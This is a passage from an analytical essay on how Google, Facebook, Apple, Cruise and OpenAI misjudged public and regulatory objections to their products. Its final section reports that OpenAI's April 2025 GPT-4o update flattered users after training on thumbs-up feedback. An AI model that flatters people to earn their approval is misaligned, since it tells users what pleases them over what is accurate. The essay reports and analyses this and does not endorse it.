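Facebook's staff were unrepresentative in a similar way, if its designers assumed from their own friend lists that members' "friends" were friends. Testing on insiders finds bugs well because software crashes for everyone, but it is much worse at finding objections, which depend on who the users are and what they have to lose. The same limitation matters for OpenAI's pre-release tests in 2025.

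Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive in 2010, attributed Buzz's problems to poor communication. "We did not understand how to communicate Google Buzz and its privacy," he said, adding that "nobody's personal information was disclosed". Sixteen years later, he similarly complained that the AI industry markets its benefits badly. His product manager, Jackson, thought Google had tested Buzz too little. Jackson's account fits the facts better, because Harriet Jacobs had understood what Buzz did.

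### Four days of fixes, twenty years of audits

Google responded quickly, making it easier on February 11 for users to hide their lists and block followers. On February 13 it stopped choosing whom people would follow and only suggested contacts. EPIC still objected that other people could follow a user automatically, leaving the user to find and block them, and complained to the FTC on February 16. Horowitz defended the approach, saying the right way to build a social product was to release it, talk to users and improve it rapidly.

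Improving a product after launch can work with users, who care mainly about what it does now. But later improvements could not change what Google had done on launch day, which was the subject of the FTC's case. Google's privacy policy had promised to ask for consent before using personal information for a new purpose. The FTC alleged that Google broke this promise by using Gmail data to build a social network, and that the buttons for declining or leaving Buzz misled people. It also alleged that Google had falsely claimed to follow the privacy principles of an agreement between the United States and the EU.

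The FTC announced a settlement on March 30, 2011, and made it final that October. The FTC's *Google, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2011) sets out the main terms, which covered all of Google's products:

- Google must not misrepresent how it protects the privacy of personal information.
- It must get users' "express affirmative consent" before sharing their information with third parties in ways that go beyond its stated practices when it collected the information.
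- It must run a comprehensive privacy program, which the FTC had never before required in a settlement.
- An independent assessor must examine that program within 180 days and then every two years for twenty years.

The settlement included no fine, and Google did not admit breaking the law. FTC commissioner J. Thomas Rosch accepted the settlement for public comment but had substantial reservations about the consent rule, which went further than anything Google had promised its users. He wondered whether Google had agreed to the rule in the hope that regulators would impose it on competitors too, in which case the settlement was less of a burden on Google than it seemed.

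Horowitz admitted only that users' anger had surprised him, so his remarks do not show what Google had expected from regulators.

### Waiting for the anger to pass

The protest against News Feed faded within weeks, and its founder, Ben Parr, changed his mind. In a 2008 article quoted in Ming's *Notes from The Facebook Effect by David Kirkpatrick*, he wrote that News Feed had "truly launched a revolution". By 2016 more than 1.5 billion people used the feed. Zuckerberg had misjudged the first reaction but had been right that users would eventually accept the feed, and that experience might well lead a chief executive to conclude that the next protest would fade too.

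The best evidence that Zuckerberg did conclude this dates from a month after the launch. Kirkpatrick (2006), in *Why Facebook matters*, found him largely untroubled by the episode, though Zuckerberg conceded that the launch had been clumsy. He told Kirkpatrick that members had complained about changes ever since Facebook expanded beyond Harvard, and that the service had only grown. This is hard to reconcile with the excitement he had expected in September. Either he had expected the usual complaints and got far more, or he noticed the pattern only afterwards.

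Later accounts agree but are less direct. Hempel (2010), in *What backlash?*, described Facebook's usual method as releasing a feature, listening to users and scaling it back while they got used to it. "Better to apologize later than to ask permission beforehand," she wrote, with some admiration. She was writing during another privacy dispute, in which American senators had sent Facebook a letter, yet the company had gained 10 million active users in less than a month. Levy said in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 52* that Facebook figured it could apologize and carry on. The weakest evidence is an anonymous tip in Gawker's *Even Facebook Employees Hate the Redesign*. The source, paraphrasing an email from Zuckerberg, said he had written that the most disruptive companies don't listen to their customers.

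Facebook did sometimes give way. In 2007 it launched Beacon, which told members' friends what they had bought on other websites. After complaints, it let members turn Beacon off and eventually discontinued it. In 2009 it let members vote on its revised terms of use, but the result would be binding only if 30 percent of users, or about 60 million people, took part, and 666,000 did. The vote is evidence that Facebook was willing to consult its members, but the threshold made a binding result unlikely.

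The News Feed protest was a poor guide to other protests because people had objected to a faster way of delivering information that their friends could already see, and many came to find it useful. By contrast, a woman does not get used to her abusive ex-husband knowing where she works. Continued use of a social network also does not necessarily show that members accept a change, because those who dislike it may stay on Facebook if all their friends are there. Regulators can keep objecting to a product whether or not they use it.

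Managers who expect every protest to fade are no longer surprised by a backlash, and they launch contested features as a calculated risk. They can still misjudge how long the anger will last. Levy said people became less forgiving of Facebook after the 2016 American election, when they looked more closely at its influence. In April 2018, as Zuckerberg prepared to testify before Congress about Facebook's handling of user data, NDTV (2018) published a list of his apologies, beginning with the letter of September 2006.

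## Apple's plan to scan photos for child abuse images, 2021

Apple prepared far more carefully than Facebook and Google, which launched first and fixed problems afterwards. It spent a few years building a system to find child abuse images in customers' online photo collections, using cryptography meant to stop Apple from seeing anything else. Apple announced the system on August 5, 2021, paused it within a month and abandoned it in December 2022.

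Apple had reasons both to scan and not to. Technology companies report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit that works with law enforcement. In 2020 nearly 300 companies sent NCMEC about 21.75 million reports, and Apple sent 265 of them, according to the child protection network ECPAT (2021). That year an Apple executive, Eric Friedman, messaged a colleague that Apple was the "greatest" platform for distributing CSAM, according to the Heat Initiative (2026), which campaigns for Apple to scan. But Apple also used privacy to advertise its phones. *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan* (Pitz) shows a Las Vegas billboard with the slogan "What happens on your iPhone, stays on your iPhone."

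### How the system was to work

Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) outlines the design, and Apple (2021) added details in a security review eight days after the announcement. The system would have started in the United States and worked as follows:

1. NCMEC and similar organizations would turn each known abuse image into a fingerprint, a number computed from the picture. Apple's fingerprinting program, NeuralHash, gives the same number to a picture and to a slightly cropped, resized or recolored copy. Apple would keep only fingerprints that at least two organizations, under different governments, had supplied.
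2. Apple would install the list, in encrypted form, on every phone as part of the operating system.
3. Before a phone uploaded a photo to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, it would compare the photo's fingerprint with the list. Encryption would hide the result even from the phone. The phone would send the photo with a "safety voucher", an encrypted package containing the result and a low-resolution copy.
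4. Apple's servers could open none of an account's vouchers until the account had about 30 matches. The method resembles cutting a key into many pieces, any 30 of which rebuild it while 29 reveal nothing.
5. Above that threshold, Apple could open the matching vouchers only. Its employees would look at the low-resolution copies and, if they confirmed the match, close the account and report the owner to NCMEC.

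The system would not have checked the photos of customers who did not use iCloud Photos. Apple considered it more private than the usual method of scanning photos on a company's servers, because Apple would learn nothing about accounts below the threshold for matching images.

### How a threshold lowers false alarms

Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging any given account at less than one in a trillion per year. It had compared 100 million harmless photos with NCMEC's fingerprints and found three false matches. It then assumed a false-match rate of one in a million, about 33 times the measured rate, and looked for a threshold of matches per account that would still meet the one-in-a-trillion limit.

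Suppose someone has 100,000 photos, all legal. At one false match per million photos, such a collection would have 0.1 false matches on average. If false matches are independent, the chance of at least $k$ of them is roughly $0.1^k / k!$, which shrinks very quickly as $k$ grows.

| Matches needed to flag the account | Chance of wrongly flagging it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 1 in 6,000 |
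| 5 | 1 in 12 million |
| 8 | 1 in 4 trillion |

A threshold of eight would therefore have been enough for this person. Apple chose 30 because it assumed every customer's collection was bigger than the biggest one it stored. By the same arithmetic, a threshold of 30 keeps the risk below one in a trillion even for someone with five million photos.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that false matches are independent. NeuralHash is designed to give near-identical pictures the same fingerprint, so if one photo in a burst of forty matched by accident, the others probably would too. Apple's human reviewers were meant to catch such cases.

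### The objection about governments

Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected at once. They feared that governments would make Apple look for other pictures, and few of them were mainly worried about accidental matches. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, called the plan "a fully built system just waiting for external pressure", as quoted in Fortune's *Apple is trying to assuage critics of its controversial software update* (2021). The Markup counted more than 7,500 signatures on an open letter from security and privacy researchers.

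On August 19 more than 90 organizations wrote to Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive. In the letter, which the ACLU (2021) published, they predicted that governments would press Apple, perhaps by law, to scan for pictures of political protests or human rights abuses, or even unflattering images of politicians. They added that the demands might spread from uploaded photos to everything stored on the phone. The signatories included groups in Hong Kong, India, Nigeria and Brazil, so they were concerned about many governments besides the American one.

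Apple could not answer this objection with an error rate, which measures how often the system mistakes one picture for another. If a government forced Apple to add the fingerprints of a few hundred protest photographs, the system would correctly match the photographs on the phones of people who had saved them. The rate of false matches would be as low as before, and Apple would be accurately identifying protesters. The threshold would protect someone who had saved only one or two of the pictures, but a government able to change the list could presumably demand a lower threshold too.

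Apple offered safeguards as well as an error rate. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported that Apple published the security review on August 13 to address fears of government misuse. Each fingerprint had to come from organizations under two different governments, so no single government could add a picture on its own. Apple would ship the same list worldwide and publish a code that users could check their copy against. Reviewers would see that a flagged protest photo was not child abuse and would not report it. Apple also promised to refuse all requests to add other images.

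These are good protections against secret tampering. However, a parliament could openly pass a law ordering Apple to drop the two-government rule and change its reviewers' instructions, and then there would be no secret tampering to detect. The only remaining protection would be Apple's promise to refuse. Critics doubted that Apple would keep that promise if a government threatened its sales or staff, and cryptography could not make the promise more believable.

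Critics raised a political objection about who could change the system's design, and Apple answered with a technical guarantee of what the system would do as designed. Engineers may be especially prone to this error because the technical question is the one they can answer. In Fischhoff's terms, Apple had got the numbers right and explained them to people who were asking about something else. Anthropic also answered the US government with a technical rebuttal in June 2026.

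### "Misunderstandings"

The best evidence of what Apple's managers thought is a memo that Sebastien Marineau-Mes, a vice-president for software, sent to the project's staff late on August 5, which 9to5Mac obtained and published in full. He wrote that some people had "misunderstandings", that "more than a few are worried about the implications", and that Apple would keep explaining the features "so people understand what we've built". He had noticed the worry, but he proposed to address it with more explanation, which is the deficit model's remedy.

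Marineau-Mes also passed on an encouraging note from Marita Rodriguez, an executive at NCMEC, who warned the team to expect "the screeching voices of the minority". Critics soon attributed the phrase to Apple, including in a tweet that TechSpot reproduced. Apple had not written it, but Marineau-Mes had called the note "incredibly motivating". Schneier (2021), in *Apple Adds a Backdoor to iMessage and iCloud Storage*, wondered whether Apple had meant the memo to leak. If it did, that was a mistake, because the phrase gave critics a slogan.

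Speaking about Apple's public announcement, Craig Federighi, the company's head of software, told The Wall Street Journal on August 13 that "a lot of messages got jumbled pretty badly", according to MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Acknowledges Confusion Around Apple Child Safety Features* (2021). Apple had introduced the photo scanning together with a separate feature that would warn children about nude pictures in the Messages app and could alert their parents. Federighi said people had connected the two and feared that Apple was reading their messages.

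Some people surely had confused the two features, but the organizations that wrote to Cook six days later described them separately and objected to each. They overstated one point, writing that people who upload photos to iCloud could not opt out, when they could have done so by turning off iCloud Photos. But their main argument did not depend on a mistake about how the system worked. In the most popular comment under MacRumors' report, a reader complained that Apple was ignoring "a large subset of people with clear understanding coupled with dissent".

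It is harder to tell whether Apple expected all this, because it has not released any forecast made before the announcement. Marineau-Mes thanked legal, public relations and "GA" (probably government affairs) staff, so the project seems to have included people whose job was to foresee trouble. Some Apple employees criticized the plan once it was public, but it is unclear whether anyone had warned against it earlier. Apple said in August 2021 that it had developed the features with child safety experts. Two years later it said it had also consulted human rights organizations and privacy specialists, but did not say when. If it consulted them only after the announcement, it missed its best chance to hear the objection early.

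### Pause, abandonment and a change of argument

On September 3, 2021, Apple postponed the launch to "collect input and make improvements". It began offering the children's feature in Messages that December but never launched the photo scanning. Apple had insisted in 2021 that its system did not comb through personal data. EFF, which had delivered a petition with more than 60,000 signatures, quotes the statement Apple gave to Wired and other journalists in December 2022: "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data."

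In the summer of 2023, Sarah Gardner, founder of the Heat Initiative, demanded to know why Apple had dropped the plan. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied on August 31 in a letter that Pitz reprints. He wrote that scanning could not be done in practice without "ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users". He said that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance", and asked how users could be sure that nobody had turned the tool on political activity or religion. He also warned that building it for one government could mean building it for others.

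In his letter, Neuenschwander made almost exactly the argument that critics had made in August 2021. The mathematics had not changed in the two years since, so Apple had apparently come to accept a claim about politics that its managers had once treated as a misunderstanding. But the letter is imperfect evidence that Apple had changed its mind, because Neuenschwander was opposing a campaign for scanning and had every reason to make the strongest case against it. Some of his points do not apply to the 2021 design. For example, he cited innocent parents whom other companies had caught sharing pictures of their babies, but a new family photo would have matched Apple's list of known abuse images only by accident.

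### The case for scanning

Many people had wanted Apple to go ahead. NCMEC called the plan "a game changer", and Senator Richard Blumenthal praised it. ECPAT applauded Apple in September 2021 for confronting the problem, and the IWF, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images online, urged Apple not to give up. The Phoenix 11, a group of survivors whose abuse was photographed, said that the loudest voices had put "hypothetical concerns" about privacy ahead of what had actually happened to people like them.

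Supporters of the plan had a serious point, because the harm to survivors was already happening, while the abuse that critics feared was a prediction about governments. The critics could reply that once Apple had installed such a system worldwide, it would be too late to find out whether they were right. The two sides were weighing a certain harm to some people against an uncertain harm to many, and knowing more about NeuralHash would not have settled which mattered more.

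After Apple dropped the plan, two survivors known as Amy and Jessica filed a proposed class action against it in December 2024 over images of their abuse on iCloud. They sought up to $32.8 billion, according to Chawake (2026), *Judge dismisses $32.8 billion iCloud CSAM lawsuit against Apple*. Their case centered on the system Apple had announced and then shelved, as The Next Web's *Apple wins dismissal of iCloud child abuse imagery lawsuit* explains. The 2021 announcement let them argue that Apple knew of the problem and had a remedy.

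In July 2026 Judge Noël Wise permanently dismissed the suit against Apple. She relied on Section 230, an American law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that she said no existing law required companies to search for such images, and that it was for lawmakers "to fix this problem". Her ruling did not depend on whether Apple's choices had contributed to the plaintiffs' injuries. In *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman argued that people are safer partly because their files are private.

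West Virginia's attorney general had also sued Apple in February 2026 under consumer protection law. *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court* (Douglas, 2026) reports that the case went back to a state court in July. The Heat Initiative reported in September that Apple made fewer than 300 reports to NCMEC in 2025, while Google, Meta, Amazon and TikTok each made more than a million.

### Would any decision have escaped attack?

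Apple probably could not have avoided criticism by choosing differently. Child safety groups had been pressing it for years before 2021, so doing nothing would have prolonged that pressure and perhaps brought lawsuits sooner. Scanning on its own servers would have been conventional, but it would have undercut Apple's privacy advertising and stood in the way of end-to-end encryption, under which only the customer can read stored files. TechSpot reported that some of Apple's security staff defended the 2021 plan partly because they hoped it would lead to such encryption. Apple has since offered the encryption as an option, without the scanning, and child safety groups now object to that.

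Apple must have expected some criticism, and to that extent it took a calculated risk. But it seems to have misjudged the critics' reasons. Its managers treated principled opposition as confusion, answered it with explanations for four weeks, and then gave way. A company that had correctly foreseen the objection would have either held firm or never announced the plan. This is an inference from Apple's behavior, though, and Apple may simply have underestimated how many people would object.

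Apple returned to the subject in November 2026 with a narrower measure. According to *Apple is bringing harmful content checks to iCloud link sharing* (Pogorelec, 2026), Apple will check iCloud files for harmful content if their owners share them through a link that anyone can open, starting with version 27.3 of its operating systems. Heer thinks the law should treat private cloud storage like the storage inside a phone, but welcomes this measure in *Public iCloud Links to Be Checked 'For Harmful Content'* (2026) because people who publish a file cannot expect it to stay private. The measure does not cover the private collections at issue in the lawsuits.

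James Baker of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organization, blamed British law for the checks, not Apple. Baker (2026) wrote that duties under the Online Safety Act required large file-sharing services to match files against known child abuse images from March, and against intimate images shared without consent from the end of September. If he is right, a government widened the list within months, as critics predicted in 2021, although it added another kind of abuse rather than political dissent. It also did so without the system Apple had abandoned, so Apple's refusal to build that system had not prevented the demand.

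## Cruise and its regulators after the October 2023 accident

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company in San Francisco, misjudged the officials who decided whether it could operate. On October 2, 2023, one of its cars ran over a woman and dragged her about 20 feet. Over the next three weeks, Cruise's staff repeatedly believed they had satisfied officials who were in fact growing angrier, and California then suspended the company's permit for driverless cars.

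This case is better documented than any of the others. The day after the suspension, Cruise and General Motors (GM), which owned almost 80 percent of Cruise, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, and Cruise (2024) published their report the following January. Many of the documents are messages that employees sent at the time on Slack, a workplace chat service, so they are free of hindsight bias. But the companies under investigation paid for the report, and the lawyers interviewed no regulators.

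Three agencies regulated Cruise. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued permits to test and deploy driverless cars. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decided whether those cars could carry paying passengers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, oversaw vehicle safety and could investigate defects.

### The accident

At 9:29 p.m. a woman who was crossing against the signal at Fifth and Market Streets paused in the road. A human-driven Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. It then drove on with her underneath, reaching 7.7 miles per hour.

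Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the technical cause, concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. But an alert human driver would not have driven on. The car's software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond to side impacts by pulling over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed by keeping the software from recognizing that the car was already in the outermost lane. The car stopped only when one of its rear wheels rotated differently from the others and triggered a fault.

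The Nissan's driver caused the accident, and Cruise's car made it worse by dragging the pedestrian. Cruise spent the next day telling people about the Nissan and said almost nothing about the dragging.

### What Cruise knew by the next morning

The first news reports blamed Cruise. The San Francisco Fire Department's news release described a woman pinned under an autonomous vehicle and left out the Nissan. Cruise employees knew this was misleading, because within three minutes the car had sent a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting her. The clip ended before the Cruise car dragged her, so they did not yet know that their own account was also incomplete.

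Cruise paged about 200 people to join an online "war room", where staff soon focused almost entirely on correcting the press. Just before midnight David Estrada, the senior vice president for government affairs, complained to his colleague Prashanthi Raman that Cruise was too afraid to release "an exonerating video". "We are under siege," she replied. At 12:53 a.m. Cruise issued a press statement about the Nissan. Its communications staff also drafted a line for reporters saying that the Cruise car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman.

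At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, an engineer and Cruise's director of systems integrity, wrote to the 77 employees in the war room's Slack channel that the car had stopped and then driven forward another one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car while it moved. "I believe so," Wood answered.

Cruise could have learned earlier that its car had dragged the pedestrian. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood on the street, but nobody told the company's leaders. A 45-second video that showed the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system notified no one until 6:28, when it had finished uploading the rest of the car's data.

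More than 100 employees joined a crisis meeting at 6:00 a.m., where Wood reported that the car had moved with the woman underneath. During the meeting Gil West, the chief operating officer, messaged six other senior leaders that the car had moved on, but did not mention the woman. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, was still working on the case against the Nissan. According to the programmer Dan Luu's notes on the report, which transcribe the messages, Vogt replied by suggesting that they simulate what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place, which he thought "might be quite powerful".

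At 6:45 a.m. the senior leaders discussed whether to add the dragging to the press statement. They decided against it, and one participant told Quinn Emanuel that they feared losing credibility if they edited the published version. Communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately, although senior members of the team now knew this was false. CNBC and ABC News reported the claim that morning, and it stayed in Cruise's briefing notes until October 13, when a lawyer wrote, "I don't think we can say this."

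### "The video speaks for itself"

Cruise treated regulators differently from the press and meant to show them everything. Estrada had at first wanted to open the briefings with a four-second clip that Vogt had cut to show only the Nissan hitting the woman. The staff who prepared the NHTSA briefing chose the full video because they did not want to "be accused of hiding the ball". They planned to summarize the accident, play the video and wait for questions, as they had done after earlier incidents.

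Cruise's team expected to have to explain the dragging. In the NHTSA preparation meeting, a deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team wrote an answer for Wood to give if asked. They had no plan for what to do if nobody asked. NHTSA had already raised the subject in an email that morning, which asked Cruise to cover how the car had behaved "following impact" and whether its systems could tell that a pedestrian was trapped underneath.

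Wood played the video in each meeting from his home computer, which had a poor internet connection.

| October 3 | Audience | The full video | The dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | Mayor's transportation adviser | Played twice, with connection problems | Not discussed, though Raman said the adviser noticed the car move again |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Froze or went blank, and once Wood paused it at the impact and never restarted it | Not discussed |
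| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and California Highway Patrol | Froze at times, and the officials say they never saw the end | Not discussed |
| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC, by telephone | Not shown (Cruise's employee says he offered it, and the CPUC's analyst denies this) | Not discussed |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transportation agency, police and fire department | Played several times without trouble | Officials noticed it and asked about it |

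After the NHTSA meeting, a Cruise lawyer wrote that it had gone "as well as it could", but that the video had cut out before the car moved again. He expected questions once the agency had the complete file, which Cruise sent at 1:40 p.m. After the DMV meeting, according to Luu's transcription, the deputy general counsel wrote to Raman that "no regulator has really clued in" to the car moving again. Neither of them called the agencies to point out the second movement.

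The two Cruise employees who first saw the video at the 3:30 meeting noticed at once that the car moved again, and one compared the moment to "a jolt of lightning", so a better connection would probably have prompted questions in the earlier meetings too. But the video was a poor way to tell anyone about the dragging, because it had no sound and showed it in only one of nine small pictures. Some DMV officials had their heads in their hands after watching the Nissan hit the woman. Jeff Bleich, Cruise's chief legal officer, watched the officials instead of the screen in the same meeting, and said he left without knowing about the dragging.

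### The written reports

NHTSA requires a written report one day after a crash like this one and an update after ten days. The agency's form calls for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise assigned the reporting to a paralegal, who said he had not heard that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

The paralegal sent his draft of the one-day report to three people, including the deputy general counsel and the lawyer who had noticed that the video cut out. The reviewers changed the draft to say that the Nissan "deflected" the pedestrian rather than "launched" her, but nobody added that the Cruise car had dragged her. For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for any updates, "in particular, any status on the ped?" An employee who thought he meant her medical condition said there were none, and the paralegal reported to NHTSA that there was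 nothing new.

Some employees told Quinn Emanuel that they thought the form covered only the collision. Quinn Emanuel disagreed, and so did the employee who had set up Cruise's reporting system, who was on vacation at the time. Cruise first described the dragging in a written report to NHTSA on November 3, after GM urged it to.

### Three weeks of false confidence

On October 6 Forbes reported that a local politician had said the car dragged the woman. Cruise had declined to comment, to avoid a new round of coverage. On October 10 the DMV asked for the complete video. On October 13 Cruise instead showed officials a longer compilation without footage from the lower front cameras, which gave the clearest view of the dragging. The officials insisted on the original, and Cruise uploaded it that day.

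NHTSA told Cruise on October 12 that it would open an investigation. Cruise's talking points for the next day's call began, "We're just a little confused by this," because the agency had not raised any concerns after the briefing. Cruise also questioned the agency's motives in the talking points.

At a meeting on October 16, the DMV and the Highway Patrol accused Cruise of misleading them. That evening, a Highway Patrol official told Raman that his colleagues felt "punked". She reported to her team that "we rehabilitated the dynamic I believe."

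On October 23 a political consultant with a contact in the governor's office warned Raman that the DMV was about to suspend Cruise's permit. Estrada called the DMV's director, who said he did not know what his staff would do. Estrada then told Bleich that there was "no indication whatsoever" that the DMV was considering revoking the permit. Vogt phoned the director the next morning in what he called a "Hail Mary". The DMV announced the suspension at 10:28 a.m.

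These messages are clear evidence of misjudgment, because the people responsible for relations with regulators were wrong about what the regulators thought. Estrada may have wanted to reassure a colleague, and the director's answer gave him some reason for hope. But GM, Cruise's owner, was surprised too. *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* (Mathews, 2024) reported that Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, had talked up Cruise's expansion plans to financial analysts earlier the same day.

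### Why Cruise misread its regulators

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, a lack of coordination and a failure to understand a regulated company's obligations to the government and the public. Its evidence suggests several more specific causes.

Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting the press. Their complaint was fair, because the first reports left out the driver who caused the accident. But they assumed everyone else was also mainly concerned with who hit the woman first. Vogt told the DMV's director that Cruise had seen the matter as mainly about the initial collision. A regulator who licenses driverless cars cares at least as much about what the car did after that collision.

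Quinn Emanuel also found an "us versus them" attitude. Within an hour of the start of the DMV briefing, Raman was complaining that the department's officials asked "insane hypotheticals". Estrada wrote that a city transportation official was "only capable of looking for fault on us". Cruise's staff had some reason to feel besieged. Mathews reports that the city had complained repeatedly about stalled cars blocking traffic, and that the head of its transportation agency had made inaccurate public statements about the data that driverless-car companies shared. People had slashed the cars' tires, and one man had chased them with a hatchet. Employees who see officials as opponents are less likely to volunteer bad news to them.

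Nobody was in charge of Cruise's response to the accident. The company had a playbook for serious incidents that assigned responsibilities, but at least one employee said that staff had "aborted" it because it was "too manually intensive". Different people attended different briefings, and those who had met the DMV did not warn the colleagues who were about to meet the city. Vogt and West closed the war room on the evening of October 3, less than a day after the accident, which dismayed some staff.

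Vogt's control of public statements worsened the lack of coordination. Employees recalled that he chose the camera angles for the press video and said that "nothing would be shared or done" with the media unless he approved it. He did not control communication with regulators as closely. On October 24 he wrote that he was "very much struggling" with the government affairs team's failure to volunteer information about the second movement and wanted to know how it had happened.

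Cruise's policy staff shared the error, unlike the European staff whose warnings Monsanto had dismissed. The popular explanation that engineers are bad at politics therefore does not fit this case well. Engineers discovered the second movement, reported it in the middle of the night and presented a chart of it to the senior leaders at 12:40 p.m. on October 3. Government affairs staff and lawyers planned the briefings, and Bleich was a former American ambassador. Quinn Emanuel criticized the policy staff for leaving an engineer to present the facts, which it considered the job of senior lawyers and government affairs staff.

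### Did Cruise mean to deceive?

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that employees set out to mislead regulators. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to city officials the same afternoon, so hiding it from the DMV would have made little sense. But the conclusion is weaker than a finding that nobody meant to deceive. The lawyers could not determine from Wood's computer which video he had played to the DMV, and one Cruise employee at the meeting agreed with the officials that it was not the full one. The lawyers also heard second-hand that someone at the meeting had said "we dodged a bullet".

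According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility in November 2024 for giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine, and federal prosecutors agreed to drop the case if the company kept to the terms of their agreement for three years.

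The two conclusions overlap less than they seem to, because Quinn Emanuel was mainly judging the spoken briefings, while the criminal charge concerned the written report. Cruise also made its admission as part of a deal that spared it a trial, so the admission is imperfect evidence of what any individual intended. The messages suggest that Cruise had no plan to conceal the dragging, but that several employees realized regulators had missed it and did not tell them. Those employees seem to have misjudged how the regulators would react to finding out for themselves.

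Cruise's silence toward the press was closer to a calculated risk. The vice president for communications advised against an update because it could start another news cycle, and wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". He was probably right about the law, but his staff were going well beyond silence by telling reporters something untrue.

### Software habits in a regulated industry

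Luu thinks the conduct that Quinn Emanuel condemned is normal in technology companies, and that most large ones would probably have been less open than Cruise. He sees the case as a clash between the culture of technology companies and that of industries where failures kill people.

Several details support him. Cruise graded the accident "Sev-0", paged its staff and opened a war room, much as a software company does when a website goes down. That routine is meant to find the fault, restore the service and close the incident, and customers rarely expect a full account. Engineers may also think it is open to hand over the raw record and answer questions about it, because a fellow engineer would find the problem in it. Safety regulators expect the company to tell them the worst fact first. On October 16, a Highway Patrol official told Cruise that it had an "affirmative duty" to volunteer information.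 GM, which had a century of experience with accidents and recalls, wanted the report to NHTSA to include the dragging. When an analyst called Cruise's handling "un-GM-like", Barra agreed.

But Luu gives an impression and does not compare Cruise with other companies. Giving reporters a statement that senior staff knew to be false would be wrong in any industry. Cruise had also operated under state permits for years and had its own system for reporting crashes, so it is hard to believe that nobody there knew the rules.

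Luu quotes an unnamed former driverless-car executive who thought internet companies handle incidents better than driverless-car companies because they get constant practice on small failures. He argued that a company that can cover up small failures will do terribly when a big one comes. NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 gives this some support. When Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports, it found four, all about minor low-speed crashes, that lacked necessary details about the crash or the driving system's part in it. If the executive is right, Cruise had been filing incomplete reports for some time before a serious accident exposed the habit.

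### Penalties and the end of the robotaxis

Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide within days of the suspension and recalled 950 vehicles to update their software. Vogt resigned, and his co-founder followed a day later. Nine more people, including leaders of the legal and government affairs teams, left in December, when Cruise also laid off about a quarter of its staff.

The fines were small compared with the more than $10 billion GM had put into Cruise. NHTSA's order imposed $1.5 million for the two incomplete reports, and Cruise offered the CPUC $112,500. With the criminal fine, the penalties came to about $2.1 million. Mathews reported that Cruise also paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million.

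Cruise might have lost its permit even if it had been more candid. The California DMV suspended the permit partly because Cruise had not disclosed the car's second movement, but also because the movement itself made the agency doubt that the cars could respond safely when a pedestrian was hurt. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED noted that the order followed several other recent crashes and growing public opposition. Speaking to Mathews after the collapse, some former employees said that the cars had not been ready and that Vogt had expanded the service too fast in 2023, while others described thorough testing.

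Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, received the CPUC's approval to operate in San Francisco at the same time as Cruise, in August 2023. It faced the same agencies and much of the same local hostility, but the DMV's order did not apply to it. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis and move the work into driver-assistance systems for its own cars. It cited the time and money needed to expand the service and growing competition. One competitor was Waymo, which had kept carrying passengers while Cruise's cars were off the road.

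## Three OpenAI product decisions in 2025

Cruise's staff misread a few officials they had met in person, whereas OpenAI learned about its hundreds of millions of users mainly from data, such as which answers they liked and how often they came back. Three times in 2025 it released a product change, met an outcry and reversed course within days. In April it released a version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model until August, that flattered people. In August it took GPT-4o away from users who had grown attached to it. It also released a new video app, Sora, that let people use famous characters without the rights holders' permission.

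### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on the April update, explains how the company trains ChatGPT's personality. The model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them.

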